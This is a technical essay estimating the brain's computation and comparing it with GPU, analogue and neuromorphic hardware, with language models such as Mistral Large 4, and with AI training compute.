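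AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* points out that Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom all estimated how much the brain computes, but that nobody seems to have estimated how much its parts communicate. TEPS (traversed edges per second) measures how fast a computer can follow links through a large random network. If following one link corresponds to one synaptic event, the brain would score between 1e13 and 1e15 TEPS.

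### Dense and sparse computation

Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs and 10 of them spike in a given millisecond. A sparse program looks up the 10 active weights and adds them. A dense program multiplies all 1,000 inputs by their weights, although 990 of the inputs are zero. The sparse program needs far fewer operations, but graphics cards get most of their speed from circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers and can't skip scattered zeros.

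The dense program would run about six times as fast as the sparse one on the B300, a recent Nvidia data-centre chip, despite doing a hundred times as many additions. The chip's matrix circuits have a peak rate of 4.5e15 FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, according to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026). At that rate, the dense program's 2,000 operations (a multiplication and an addition for each input) take about 0.4 trillionths of a second. The sparse program needs ordinary integer instructions to work out where each weight is stored, and the chip can execute only about 3.75e13 of those per second, 120 times fewer. If each of the 10 active inputs takes 10 instructions, the sparse program finishes in about 2.7 trillionths of a second.

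This comparison assumes that the weights are already on the chip. If the chip has to fetch them from memory, the sparse program has the advantage of needing only 10 of the 1,000. But memory delivers data in blocks, so fetching one byte from each of ten scattered places wastes most of each block and reduces that advantage.

The same problem affects Byrnes's suggestion that dendrites mostly compute ANDs and ORs, which a chip could do with much less than one FLOP per synaptic event. Logical operations don't run on the matrix circuits. If the program packs its data into 32-bit words, one instruction can perform 32 ANDs, which raises the B300's rate to about 1.2e15 ANDs per second. That is still below its rate for 8-bit multiplications and additions.

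The reader who questioned Byrnes's GPT-3 comparison used this point to challenge his figure of 1e14 FLOP/s. Most pairs of neurons in the cortex are not connected, even nearby ones, so a dense program would need at least ten times as many weights as there are connections, most of them zero. If it applied 1e15 weights 100 times per second, it would perform 1e17 operations per second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. Byrnes told another commenter that a program doesn't have to copy the brain's connections. He thinks the cortex may represent each thing by a small random set of active neurons, whereas a program could give each thing a serial number and look it up in a table. That would avoid the dense multiplication, but nobody has written such a program for what the cortex does.

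Some Nvidia chips can skip weights that are zero if the zeros fall in a regular pattern, two out of every four, which halves the multiplications. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) tested three chips using 16-bit numbers and found that the equivalent dense work took 1.5 to 1.8 times as much energy. Most of the saving in arithmetic therefore became a saving in energy. The brain's missing connections don't follow such a regular pattern.

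### One graphics card or thousands

Byrnes and Cannell disagree about how much memory bandwidth matters. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes quotes Cannell's observation that GPUs from about 2022 could perform up to 1e15 low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 1e12 bytes per second from memory. Cannell considers this 1,000-to-1 ratio a serious defect. The ratio is close to 1 to 1 in the brain, where every synapse both stores and computes.

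Byrnes thinks an RTX 4090 would probably be enough for human-level AI. The card fetches about 1e12 bytes per second from memory. A program that handles 1e14 synaptic events per second and fetches one byte for each needs 1e14 bytes per second, the bandwidth of 100 cards. Byrnes argues that human-level AI needs far less, because an adult brain stores only about 10 GB of information and one card can read 10 GB a hundred times per second.

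A card also has to hold the data, and the RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory:

| What the program stores and fetches | Total size | Cards needed to hold it | Cards needed for bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte for each of 1e14 synapses, fetched once per second | 100 TB | 4,200 | 100 |
| The same, fetched once every ten seconds | 100 TB | 4,200 | 10 |
| 100 GB of knowledge, read 100 times per second | 100 GB | 5 | 10 |
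| 10 GB of knowledge, read 100 times per second | 10 GB | 1 | 1 |

A program that has to store every synapse separately runs out of memory long before it runs out of bandwidth. In a reply to Byrnes, an engineer who works on AI chips similarly estimated that 17 data-centre processors could do the brain's arithmetic at their rated speed, but that storing 68 TB of weights would take about 960. Cannell also thinks memory is the main constraint, and estimates that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 graphics processors.

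The dispute therefore depends on whether a program can replace the brain's 1e14 synapses with a much smaller store of knowledge and still do the same thinking. If using compressed knowledge takes much more computation, as Cannell seems to have objected, Byrnes can be right about how much a person knows but wrong about how large a working system has to be.

His figures also imply that the program must do 100 operations for every byte it fetches, since it does 1e14 operations per second while fetching 1e12 bytes per second. An image-recognition program can easily do that, because it reuses its edge detectors across the whole picture. But a language model writing for one user uses each weight only once per token (a word or part of a word), for one multiplication and one addition, so with 8-bit weights it does two operations per byte. On an RTX 4090, such a model could use only about 2% of the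 1e14 FLOP/s.

If Byrnes's unexplained hundredfold cut for a silicon-native method is correct, the program would need only 1e12 FLOP/s, and one operation per byte would be enough. His conclusion about bandwidth, unlike his conclusion about the card's arithmetic, depends on that cut unless the program can reuse its weights the way an image-recognition program does.

Byrnes's revised limit of 100 GB makes the one-card claim harder to defend, because 100 GB doesn't fit in an RTX 4090's memory. Five cards could hold it and together read all of it 50 times per second. Byrnes says the change has little effect on his view because he had already left room for error.

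He also doubts that thinking requires reading everything in memory. Someone looking at a painting may not think of a silly drawing from school until a friend mentions it, which suggests that the brain doesn't check every memory against what it sees. If a program needs only a tenth of its knowledge at a time, a 100 GB store takes no more bandwidth than a 10 GB store read in full, but the program still has to keep the other nine-tenths somewhere it can reach quickly.

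A system also needs memory for its current activity. Byrnes expects this to be small, since the neocortex has only about 20 billion neurons. But one byte per neuron would take 20 GB, most of the card's memory, and reading those bytes 100 times per second would require twice the card's bandwidth. His claim holds only if the program doesn't keep track of individual neurons.

### Serving many users at once

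Companies that run language models reduce the memory problem by processing many requests together, which is called batching. The chip fetches each weight once and applies it to every request in the batch. If a chip performs two operations per byte fetched for one request, it performs 200 per byte for a batch of 100.

Language models do something similar when they read a long text, because they can process many of its tokens in parallel. When they write, they have to finish each token before starting the next. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the energy used in both cases by a small model with 370 million weights on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Writing took about 10 joules per token. Reading a 16,000-token text took 0.0009 joules per token, about 11,000 times less, although the model does a similar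 amount of arithmetic on each token.

Fetching weights explains only a little of this gap. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 740 megabytes, and even an RTX 4090 could fetch them 1,350 times per second. The H100 generated only about 13 tokens per second, so it must have been doing something else nearly all the time, such as waiting for software to start the next step, while still using power. Parallel work spreads this overhead, as well as the weight fetching, over thousands of tokens.

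Batching reduces each user's share of the hardware, but not the total needed to run one copy. If a system needs 4,200 cards to hold its weights, it needs all 4,200 even to serve one user. Batching also requires all users to share the same weights. Byrnes expects human-level AI to keep learning while it works, and the weights of copies that learn different things would gradually diverge unless the copies stored what they learned outside the shared weights.

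Sparse programs also benefit less from batching. Suppose each user's request needs a random 1% of the weights. With 100 users, the chip has to fetch about 63% of all the weights, and each fetched weight serves 1.6 users on average. In a dense program, each fetched weight would serve all 100 users.

### Joules per operation

When the three measured Nvidia chips did nothing but multiply dense blocks of 16-bit numbers, the A100 from 2020 used about 0.56 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP, the RTX 4090 about 0.53, and the H800, a version of the H100, about 0.38. Nvidia's peak rate for the B300 would imply 0.2 to 0.3 picojoules per 8-bit operation if the chip draws between 1,000 and 1,400 watts at that speed. This is probably a best case, because it is calculated from an advertised peak and an assumed power draw.

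The energy used to fetch data is harder to separate from the energy used by everything else a card does. The RTX 4090 drew 189 watts in the arithmetic test. If it draws the same power while fetching 1e12 bytes per second, each byte takes about 190 picojoules, roughly 360 times as much as a FLOP. That figure includes the energy the card uses just to stay on, so the memory alone takes less.

These figures allow a rough comparison with the brain's 20 watts. The first and last rows are the ends of Carlsmith's range:

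| Synaptic events per second | FLOP per event | Brain's energy per FLOP | Power for the arithmetic on RTX 4090s | Power to fetch one byte per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1 | 2 pJ | 5 W | 1.9 kW |
| 1e14 | 10 | 0.02 pJ | 530 W | 19 kW |
| 1e15 | 100 | 0.0002 pJ | 53 kW | 190 kW |

A gaming card uses about a quarter as much energy per operation as the brain if the low estimate is correct, and about 2,700 times as much if the high estimate is correct. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026), Chiel, Coggan and colleagues call brains by far the most energy-efficient computing devices known, but accept that it may be impossible to express this in watts per FLOP until researchers define a biological equivalent of a FLOP. Comparing total power, such as 20 watts for a brain and more than 20 megawatts for the largest supercomputer,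 doesn't show which is more efficient, because the two do different work.

In the table's middle row, fetching one byte per event takes about 36 times as much power as the arithmetic. Halving the arithmetic while fetching the same amount of data would save only about 1% of the total energy. Storing fewer weights, or using each one more often, would save much more.

Chips in use often fall well short of these figures. *FCDC* (2026) measured an Nvidia A40 running a language model's attention step, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. The chip used 20 to 1,800 times as much energy as the paper's formula for arithmetic and memory predicted, mostly because the formula leaves out the power the board draws even when idle, about 70 watts.

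The same tests show how little energy lower precision can save. Storing the weights of Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, in 4 bits instead of 16 cut the weight data to a quarter, but it reduced the energy per generated token by a factor of only about 1.3. The test covered a single user on one older chip, and the saving might be larger or smaller for a batch of users. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that imitating a synapse with 4 bits of precision would take a quarter of the energy needed for one with 16.

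New chips don't automatically deliver their advertised gains either. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) compared an RTX 5080, a newer gaming card, with an H100 at multiplying dense 8-bit matrices. In one test the RTX 5080 reached 0.233 trillion FLOP/s, about a quarter of the H100's speed. Both results are so far below the chips' capabilities that the software is probably more responsible than the hardware.

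### Analogue chips that tolerate noise

Digital chips use extra energy to keep every bit reliable. An analogue chip can tolerate some error and do arithmetic with physical quantities, much as a synapse does. In analogue in-memory computing, a memory cell stores a weight as its conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. The chip applies a voltage that represents the input, and the resulting current is the voltage times the conductance. Currents from many cells add up in one wire, so the chip multiplies and adds without moving any weights.

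The result is inexact. The cells' conductances don't exactly match their programmed values and drift over time, and reading the cells adds random noise. The chip also needs converters to turn digital inputs into voltages and the summed currents into digital numbers. The power and area that analogue circuits need grow exponentially with precision, so the approach makes sense only for programs that can work with low precision. Cannell recalls from the literature that digital circuits become the better choice at about 8 bits.

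*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by IBM researchers, reports the best-developed test on language models. The researchers retrained two small models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, to cope with analogue errors. Each original model generated text, and a copy learned to reproduce the original's outputs while random noise disturbed the copy's weights. Noise of 2% to 3% of the largest weight in each group worked best. The retraining used less than 1% as much text as the original training.

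Büchel and colleagues then added noise based on measurements of real analogue hardware. The retrained models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs, while ordinary models did worse. This is good evidence that a language model can tolerate noisy arithmetic if it is trained to. But the team assumed that digital circuits would handle attention and other steps at 16 bits, so only part of the model was exposed to noise.

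Attention may need that protection. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) studies noise in the stored results that a language model keeps for earlier tokens. Errors in the first few tokens and the most recent ones did the most harm. Protecting the vulnerable parts reduced the average perplexity from 33.91 to 11.95. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between for each token, so lower is better.)

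Larger models and harder tasks have given weaker results. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's score on a reasoning task under analogue noise rose from 37.98% to 70.74% after training with small added sets of weights. The gap with the digital version shrank from nearly 30% to about 15%, which is still large. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, used a similar method on models of up to 8 billion weights and also improved their performance under noise. They had to accumulate small changes before applying them, because an analogue cell has too few distinct states to record each one. According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), most earlier work covered models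 of 1 to 3 billion weights. These are far smaller than the leading models.

Büchel and colleagues mention energy savings of up to three orders of magnitude over the best graphics processors. The figure comes from another paper, on chips with stacked layers of analogue memory running a particular kind of model. The team's own experiments test accuracy. Other researchers had confirmed this sort of training on chips running networks with fewer than 50 million weights.

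Even a very efficient analogue array may save much less once the rest of the system is included. Suppose the multiplications it takes over account for 80% of a digital chip's energy, and the array does them with a hundredth as much:

| What the total includes | Energy compared with the digital chip | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| The array and the remaining digital work | 20.8% | 4.8 times |
| Converters that use 10% of the original energy | 30.8% | 3.2 times |
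| A second attempt at every task, to make up for errors | 61.6% | 1.6 times |

The percentages are hypothetical, but they show why a hundredfold saving in one part of a chip isn't a hundredfold saving for the whole system. The published accuracy results make analogue hardware a plausible way to save energy, but they don't show that tolerating noise saves energy on a full language model once the energy used for conversion and correction is counted.

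*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes building an analogue machine that can run only one model, because the weights are fixed in the hardware. The machine would not need to fetch or rewrite the weights, but it also could not run a system that keeps changing its weights as it learns.

An analogue chip performs the same multiplications and additions as a digital one, so any gain is in joules per operation. A brain-based estimate in FLOP/s would stay the same.

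### Neuromorphic and probabilistic chips

Neuromorphic chips copy other features of the brain. Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 small cores, each with its own memory, so the weights stay next to the circuits that use them. The cores send only nonzero messages and can skip weights that are zero. The chip is fully digital, so it imitates the brain's sparse signals and local memory but not its noise.

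Abreu and colleagues, some of whom work at Intel, adapted a language model for it. The model's weights are all −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale, so it can add and subtract instead of multiplying. They compared its energy use with that of conventional models on an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for devices such as robots:

| Model and chip | Writing, millijoules per token | Reading, millijoules per token |
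|---|---|---|
| Adapted model on Loihi 2 (estimated) | 405 | 3.7 |
| Adapted model on an H100 | about 10,000 | 0.9 to 6.1 |
| Llama-style model on a Jetson | 719 to 1,200 | 6.8 to 11.7 |
| Qwen2 on a Jetson | 785 to 1,200 | 4.4 to 17.9 |

When generating text, Loihi 2 used a little over half as much energy as the Jetson did in its best result, and was almost three times as fast. Abreu and colleagues call these results preliminary. They ran one block of the model on a single chip and estimated the whole model's performance from that and from tests on a larger system.

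The comparison also favours Loihi 2 in some ways. The models on the Jetson used 16-bit numbers, while Loihi's weights had 8 bits. If lower precision brought the Jetson the same 1.3-fold saving as the A40, Loihi's advantage in writing text would shrink from 1.8 to about 1.4. The adapted model was also less capable, averaging about 40% on six language tests compared with Qwen2's 51.1%. Abreu and colleagues attribute much of that difference to how the models were trained.

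The H100 becomes more efficient than Loihi 2 when it can process a long text in parallel, using 0.9 millijoules per token against 3.7. A neuromorphic chip therefore looks most useful where batching isn't possible, as in a robot that has to respond to one person immediately, and less useful for a company serving thousands of users.

About 35% of the model's weights in this experiment are zero, which saved energy because the chip could skip calculations, but didn't save memory. Storing only the nonzero weights would take 7.5 times as much space as storing all the weights, because the chip would also have to record each one's position. The largest Loihi 2 system has 1,152 chips and can hold 128 billion synapses, so storing 1e14 synapses would take about 780 such systems.

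Probabilistic chips are built from circuits that flip between 0 and 1 at random, and a program controls how often each value comes up. Such a chip could save energy when an algorithm needs random samples, for example to explore many possible solutions, because a digital chip has to calculate its random numbers. But it is inefficient for computing averages. If a circuit produces 1 half the time, estimating that rate to within one percentage point takes about 2,500 independent flips, whereas a digital chip can store the rate in a single 8-bit number. A program that uses only the average effect of a noisy synapse therefore doesn't need the random flips.

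## What current AI systems show

We can test brain-based estimates more directly with existing AI systems. If a program does something a brain does, we can count the program's operations instead of guessing what each synapse contributes. The test is only partial, because no program does everything a brain does, and the tasks programs do well may be the ones that suit chips best.

### Scaling up from the retina

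Carlsmith calls this approach the functional method. It takes the FLOP/s that a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales that figure up to the whole brain, as Moravec did from the retina. The estimate can be wrong if the program does only some of that part's job, if it uses more operations than the job requires, or if the rest of the brain works differently.

To get his figure of 1e9 calculations per second for the retina, Moravec divided the field of view into a million patches, one for each fibre of the optic nerve. He assumed that the retina checks each patch for edges and motion ten times per second, roughly the rate at which people can no longer tell separate pictures apart. In his experience with robot vision, each check took about 100 calculations.

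The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to changes in brightness, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump. Newer estimates therefore use neural networks trained to predict the retina's spikes. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues built one that predicts how a salamander's retina responds to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the cells' responses at more than 0.7, not far below the retina's reliability of 0.8.

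That network needs about 2e10 FLOP/s, but it is unclear how many cells to divide this by. A typical experiment covers 5 to 15 cells, which gives about 2e9 FLOP/s per cell. Predicting more cells adds work only in the last layer, so a version covering 2,500 cells would need only about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell. For the million output cells of a human retina, the total is 2e15 FLOP/s at the higher rate and 1e13 at the lower one. Carlsmith uses the lower rate but says he has no clear way to choose. Using a 2017 network by Batty and colleagues, based on primate cells, he estimates 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole retina.

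The next step is to scale up to the whole brain, which adds more uncertainty:

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's 1e9 | From the 2019 network's 1e13 | From the 2017 network's 1e14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |
| Mass | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
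| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |

Moravec preferred to scale by mass and volume, because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg preferred to count neurons. The retina also probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, and its cells have fewer connections and less feedback.

Carlsmith suspects the networks do far more computation than the retina's job requires. EfficientNet-B2, a program that recognises objects in pictures, uses about 1e10 FLOP/s to process ten colour pictures per second. The salamander network uses twice that on black-and-white pictures with a sixtieth as many numbers. Part of the difference may be that predicting a cell's exact spikes is harder than extracting the information an animal needs.

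### Scaling up from the visual cortex

Carlsmith's other example compares the visual cortex with programs that classify pictures. By 2020, these programs could sort pictures into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy. (One person named the right category within five guesses for 94.9% of pictures.) Their early layers also detect lines and edges at different angles, as neurons in the primary visual cortex do.

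In 2019, Cadena and colleagues used a picture classifier to predict the activity of neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys. They recorded 307 neurons, but pictures explained more than 15% of the variation in activity in only about half of them. In that half, pictures explained about 28% of the variation on average, and the classifier accounted for 51.6% of this explainable part, or about 14% of the total. Some of the rest is probably noise, but some may come from other work the neurons do. In mice, the same area also responds to the animal's own movements and to its estimate of where it is in a maze.

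An estimate of the neocortex's computation based on an image classifier depends heavily on what share of the visual cortex's work is classifying pictures, which is unknown. The visual cortex is about 18% of the neocortex, and EfficientNet-B2 uses 1e10 FLOP/s to classify ten pictures per second. If classification is a tenth of the visual cortex's work, that scales up to about 6e11 FLOP/s for the whole neocortex. If it is a thousandth, the figure is 6e13. ResNet-152, an older classifier, would need 1e11 FLOP/s at the same rate, so starting from it would raise both estimates tenfold.

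The programs of 2020 also fell short of human vision. Many lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on ObjectNet, a harder set of photographs of everyday objects. They also distinguished only 1,000 categories, while people can distinguish 30,000 by one generous estimate. For these reasons, Carlsmith gave the functional method less weight than counting synaptic events. He treated the visual cortex comparison as only weak evidence that his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s isn't much too low.

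### What a language model uses as it writes

Language models do a much wider range of human work than picture classifiers. The companies behind the strongest models mostly don't publish how large those models are, but we can calculate the compute for models whose weights anyone can download. The French company Mistral released the weights of one such model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

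Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion weights but uses only 52 billion for each token, according to Mistral (2026). Mistral's page for the preview version of 6 October gave 49 billion. The model is a "mixture of experts": most of its weights belong to separate sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of these work on any one token. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, each token uses four of 128 experts, plus one that is always active.

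Each active weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 1e11 FLOP. At 50 tokens per second, the model performs about 5e12 FLOP/s, which is about 1/190 of Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s and half the low end of his range. Using the preview's 49 billion weights would lower the result by 6%.

Fifty tokens per second is also much faster than a person writes. The advanced typist in Zheng and Meister's study typed 120 words per minute, or about 2.7 tokens per second if a token is three-quarters of a word. At that speed, the model would need only 3e11 FLOP/s.

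Much of this reduction in computation comes from leaving 95% of the weights idle for each token, similar to how the brain leaves most of its neurons silent at any moment. If the model used all of its weights for every token, it would need 1e14 FLOP/s. The idle weights still have to be stored, and at one byte each they would fill the memory of 44 RTX 4090 graphics cards. According to news.at, all the examples in the model's documentation use eight graphics processors.

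The calculation leaves out attention (the comparison with earlier tokens). Attention takes little computation for short texts, but the amount grows with their length, and Mistral Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens. In a model with GPT-3's dimensions (96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide), comparing one new token with a million earlier ones would take about 5e12 FLOP, 45 times as much as Mistral Large 4's active weights need per token. Newer designs can reduce this work, so the figure illustrates how much computation attention can add for long texts and is not an estimate for Mistral Large 4.

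| What runs | FLOP/s | How many times smaller than 1e15 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy at a typist's speed | 3e11 | 3,600 |
| One copy at 50 tokens per second | 5e12 | 190 |
| The same, using every weight | 1e14 | 10 |
| The same, with 52 billion active weights and GPT-3-style attention to a million tokens | 2e14 | 4 |
| One hundred copies at 50 tokens per second | 5e14 | 2 |

The last row matters because developers can run many copies of a model on one problem. About 190 copies running at once would use 1e15 FLOP/s. If a problem needs that many copies to match one person, most of the apparent saving in compute disappears.

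### Compute per solved task

Comparing FLOP/s can be misleading, since a system that does little computation each second may take a very long time to finish. It is fairer to compare the total computation used to solve a task, including reasoning, checking and failed attempts.

Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4 scores 48% on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, a set of programming tests, and measures the model's average use in millions of tokens per task. If a task takes 5 million tokens and the score is the share of tasks solved, the model uses about 10 million tokens, or 1e18 FLOP, for each task it solves.

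That may be too high, because a program that works in many steps submits much of the same text again at each step, and the computer can store its earlier results. If only a tenth of the tokens need new computation, a solved task takes 1e17 FLOP. A brain would perform the same number of operations in these times:

| Brain's computing rate | If every token needs computation | If a tenth do |
|---|---|---|
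| 1e13 FLOP/s | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| 1e15 FLOP/s | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1e17 FLOP/s | 11 seconds | 1 second |

If a programmer would need two hours for the task, the model uses between 1/67 and 1/7 as much computation as the brain, assuming the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s. With a brain estimate of 1e13 FLOP/s, the model uses between 1.5 and 15 times as much. We therefore can't say which uses fewer operations without settling the brain estimate, which the comparison should help us do.

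Counting failures this way also assumes that another attempt might succeed. If the model always solves the same 48% of tasks and never the rest, repeating the attempts adds computation but no solutions. Repeated attempts also help only if there is a way to recognise a correct one. Automatic tests can do that for some programs, but not for a scientific theory that nobody knows how to check.

Mistral Large 4 fails more often on harder work. It scored 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept an AI's code changes. This was the highest score among the openly available models Mistral compared. In a blind comparison of code, graders preferred the answers of Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, 78% of the time. Mistral Large 4's low computing requirement therefore does not show how much computing the best current performance needs. Nearly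 all the scores come from Mistral's own announcement, although outside organisations designed the tests.

The amount of computation per solved task can also fall quickly. After the preview, Mistral spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a text-based command window, the score rose from 28% to 41% while the number of output tokens fell by 30%. Output tokens per solved task therefore fell by about half. Taking account of the higher number of active weights changes this very little. (The preview's score was Mistral's own measurement, so the two results may not be perfectly comparable.)

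Tokens per task also vary between models with similar abilities. GLM-5.3, another open model, scored about the same on the coding index but used nearly twice as many tokens. If three weeks of training or a change of model can double or halve the number of tokens, current counts are far from a minimum.

### Training compute

Current AI systems seem to need a lot of computation for training. Thirty years is about 1e9 seconds, so a brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s does about 1e24 FLOP by age 30. This total includes learning if Carlsmith is right that learning fits within his range. He cites energy use as weak evidence for this. Maintaining neurons' resting voltage and sending spikes takes more than half of the neocortex's energy, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If computation is proportional to energy use, adding learning would less than double the total.

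Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that training took about 2e25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5e26 for xAI's Grok 4. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP, which we can calculate from its 175 billion weights and roughly 300 billion training tokens. Each weight takes about six operations per token, because training involves computing backwards from the error as well as forwards to the output.

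| System | Training FLOP | Compared with 30 years at 1e13 FLOP/s | At 1e15 | At 1e17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3e23 | 30 times | 0.3 times | 0.003 times |
| GPT-4 | 2e25 | 2,000 times | 20 times | 0.2 times |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 50,000 times | 500 times | 5 times |

At Carlsmith's preferred figure for the brain's computation, Grok 4's training took as much computation as 500 people do in their first 30 years. But one training run can supply any number of copies, while every person has to learn separately. Spread over a million copies, Grok 4's training comes to 5e20 FLOP each. Sharing the training this way makes it affordable for a company, but it doesn't make the learning method more efficient.

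The brain's total of 1e24 FLOP also leaves out the evolutionary trial and error that gave newborns a brain structure that helps them learn. Similarly, developers' totals usually cover the final training run and not the earlier experiments that led to its design. The genome is too small to hold most of what an adult knows, but it could still encode a very good way of learning.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes notes that the ratio of training compute to running compute seems to be about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than for AI systems extrapolated from language models. He says he has no great explanation. Part of the difference is that a person learns while using their brain, so "training" it for 30 years takes exactly as much computation as running it for 30 years.

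A language model can process text in training much faster than it can write it, but training takes about three times as much computation per token. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which took as much computation as writing 900 billion. Writing that many at 50 tokens per second would take 570 years, or 19 times the human figure of 30 years. This ratio depends on the amount of training text, not on the model's size, so training on 30 trillion tokens would raise it to 1,900.

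These gaps are much smaller than Byrnes's seven orders of magnitude, which at 50 tokens per second would require about 1.7e17 training tokens. No developer has trained a language model on nearly that much text. His puzzle is therefore mostly about reaching human level by extending current methods, and better methods might avoid it. In a discussion he quotes, the AI researcher Richard Ngo cites an OpenAI analysis that found a 44-fold improvement in algorithms over seven years. At that rate, a 500-fold reduction would take between 11 and 12 years. However, OpenAI measured the improvement on image classifiers, and it may not continue that long or apply to all human abilities.

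### Learning from fewer words

A child learns language from far fewer words than a language model does. A child who hears 15,000 words a day will hear about 100 million by age 18. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words, which is over 2,000 times as many. In Go, someone who played ten games every day for 30 years would play about 110,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played 5 million, and a larger version played 29 million.

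Children get much more than words, though. The cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, which adds up to about 6e17 bits over 18 years of waking life. That is more than 100,000 times as many bits as it takes to store GPT-3's training text. Most of those bits are repetitive, since one moment usually looks much like the next. Children born blind also learn to speak, so the amount of visual data can't fully explain how well people learn language.

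Another possibility is that the brain learns more from each word because it does more computation per word. At 1e15 FLOP/s, an 18-year-old's brain has performed about 6e23 FLOP, or 6e15 for each word heard. GPT-3's training took about 1.4e12 FLOP per word, some 4,000 times less. On these figures, the two totals are within a factor of two of each other, but the 18-year-old has heard far fewer words than GPT-3 was trained on.

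The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the brain uses most of its computation for things other than language, such as seeing and moving. If language takes a tenth of the total, the brain still does about 400 times as much computation per word as GPT-3's training did, but at the low end of Carlsmith's range it would do only about four times as much.

This complicates the savings view most for skills with few examples, such as repairing an unfamiliar machine, because developers don't have more data to make up for a smaller network. But a larger network won't necessarily learn from less data, because it can memorise a small set of examples without learning the general pattern. Brains show that learning from few words is possible, but not how many operations per word it requires.

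When text is scarce, developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces new experience by attempting tasks. Three extra weeks of this training improved Mistral's results. But the model has to make more attempts, which all take computation, so reinforcement learning isn't necessarily more efficient.

### Whether the saving is real

Running a language model takes few operations by the brain's standard, but it isn't clear how much of the brain's work the model replaces. If Mistral Large 4 did the work of the tenth of the cortex that Byrnes assigns, as a guess, to language and abstract concepts, its saving would depend heavily on the total for the whole brain:

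| Whole brain | A tenth of it | Compared with Mistral Large 4 at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 FLOP/s | 1e12 | The model uses 5 times as much |
| 1e14 FLOP/s | 1e13 | The model uses half as much |
| 1e15 FLOP/s | 1e14 | The model uses a 20th as much |
| 1e17 FLOP/s | 1e16 | The model uses a 2,000th as much |

Running the functional method forwards from the same guess gives about 5e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. This is a weak reason to take the lower half of his range seriously, because the model can't do everything that the corresponding tenth of the cortex does, and the speed of 50 tokens per second is arbitrary. At a typist's speed, the result would be 3e12 FLOP/s, below the range.

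The model also does things that no person can. It accepts a million tokens at once, and Mistral says it handles more than 160 languages. Some of its weights and training compute went into knowledge that a human-level system wouldn't need. But a person can keep learning for years, work with physical objects, and notice when a plan that seemed good last month has stopped making sense. Because of these differences, we can't work out from this model how many operations a system with exactly human abilities would need.

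If Christiano is right that the brain is nearly optimal at some tasks, programming and writing essays are unlikely to be among them, because both are recent inventions. There would be much better evidence for the savings view if programs matched people, with a hundredth of the operations, at a task the brain has had far longer to evolve for, such as moving through a forest or judging what another person intends.

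Even a real saving wouldn't show that noise and redundancy were its source, because Mistral's model also differs from the brain in its training, its tasks, its arithmetic and the way it selects which weights to use. To find out how much noise and redundancy matter, researchers would need to compare two systems that reach the same performance after the same training, one with those features and one without, and count the operations in each.
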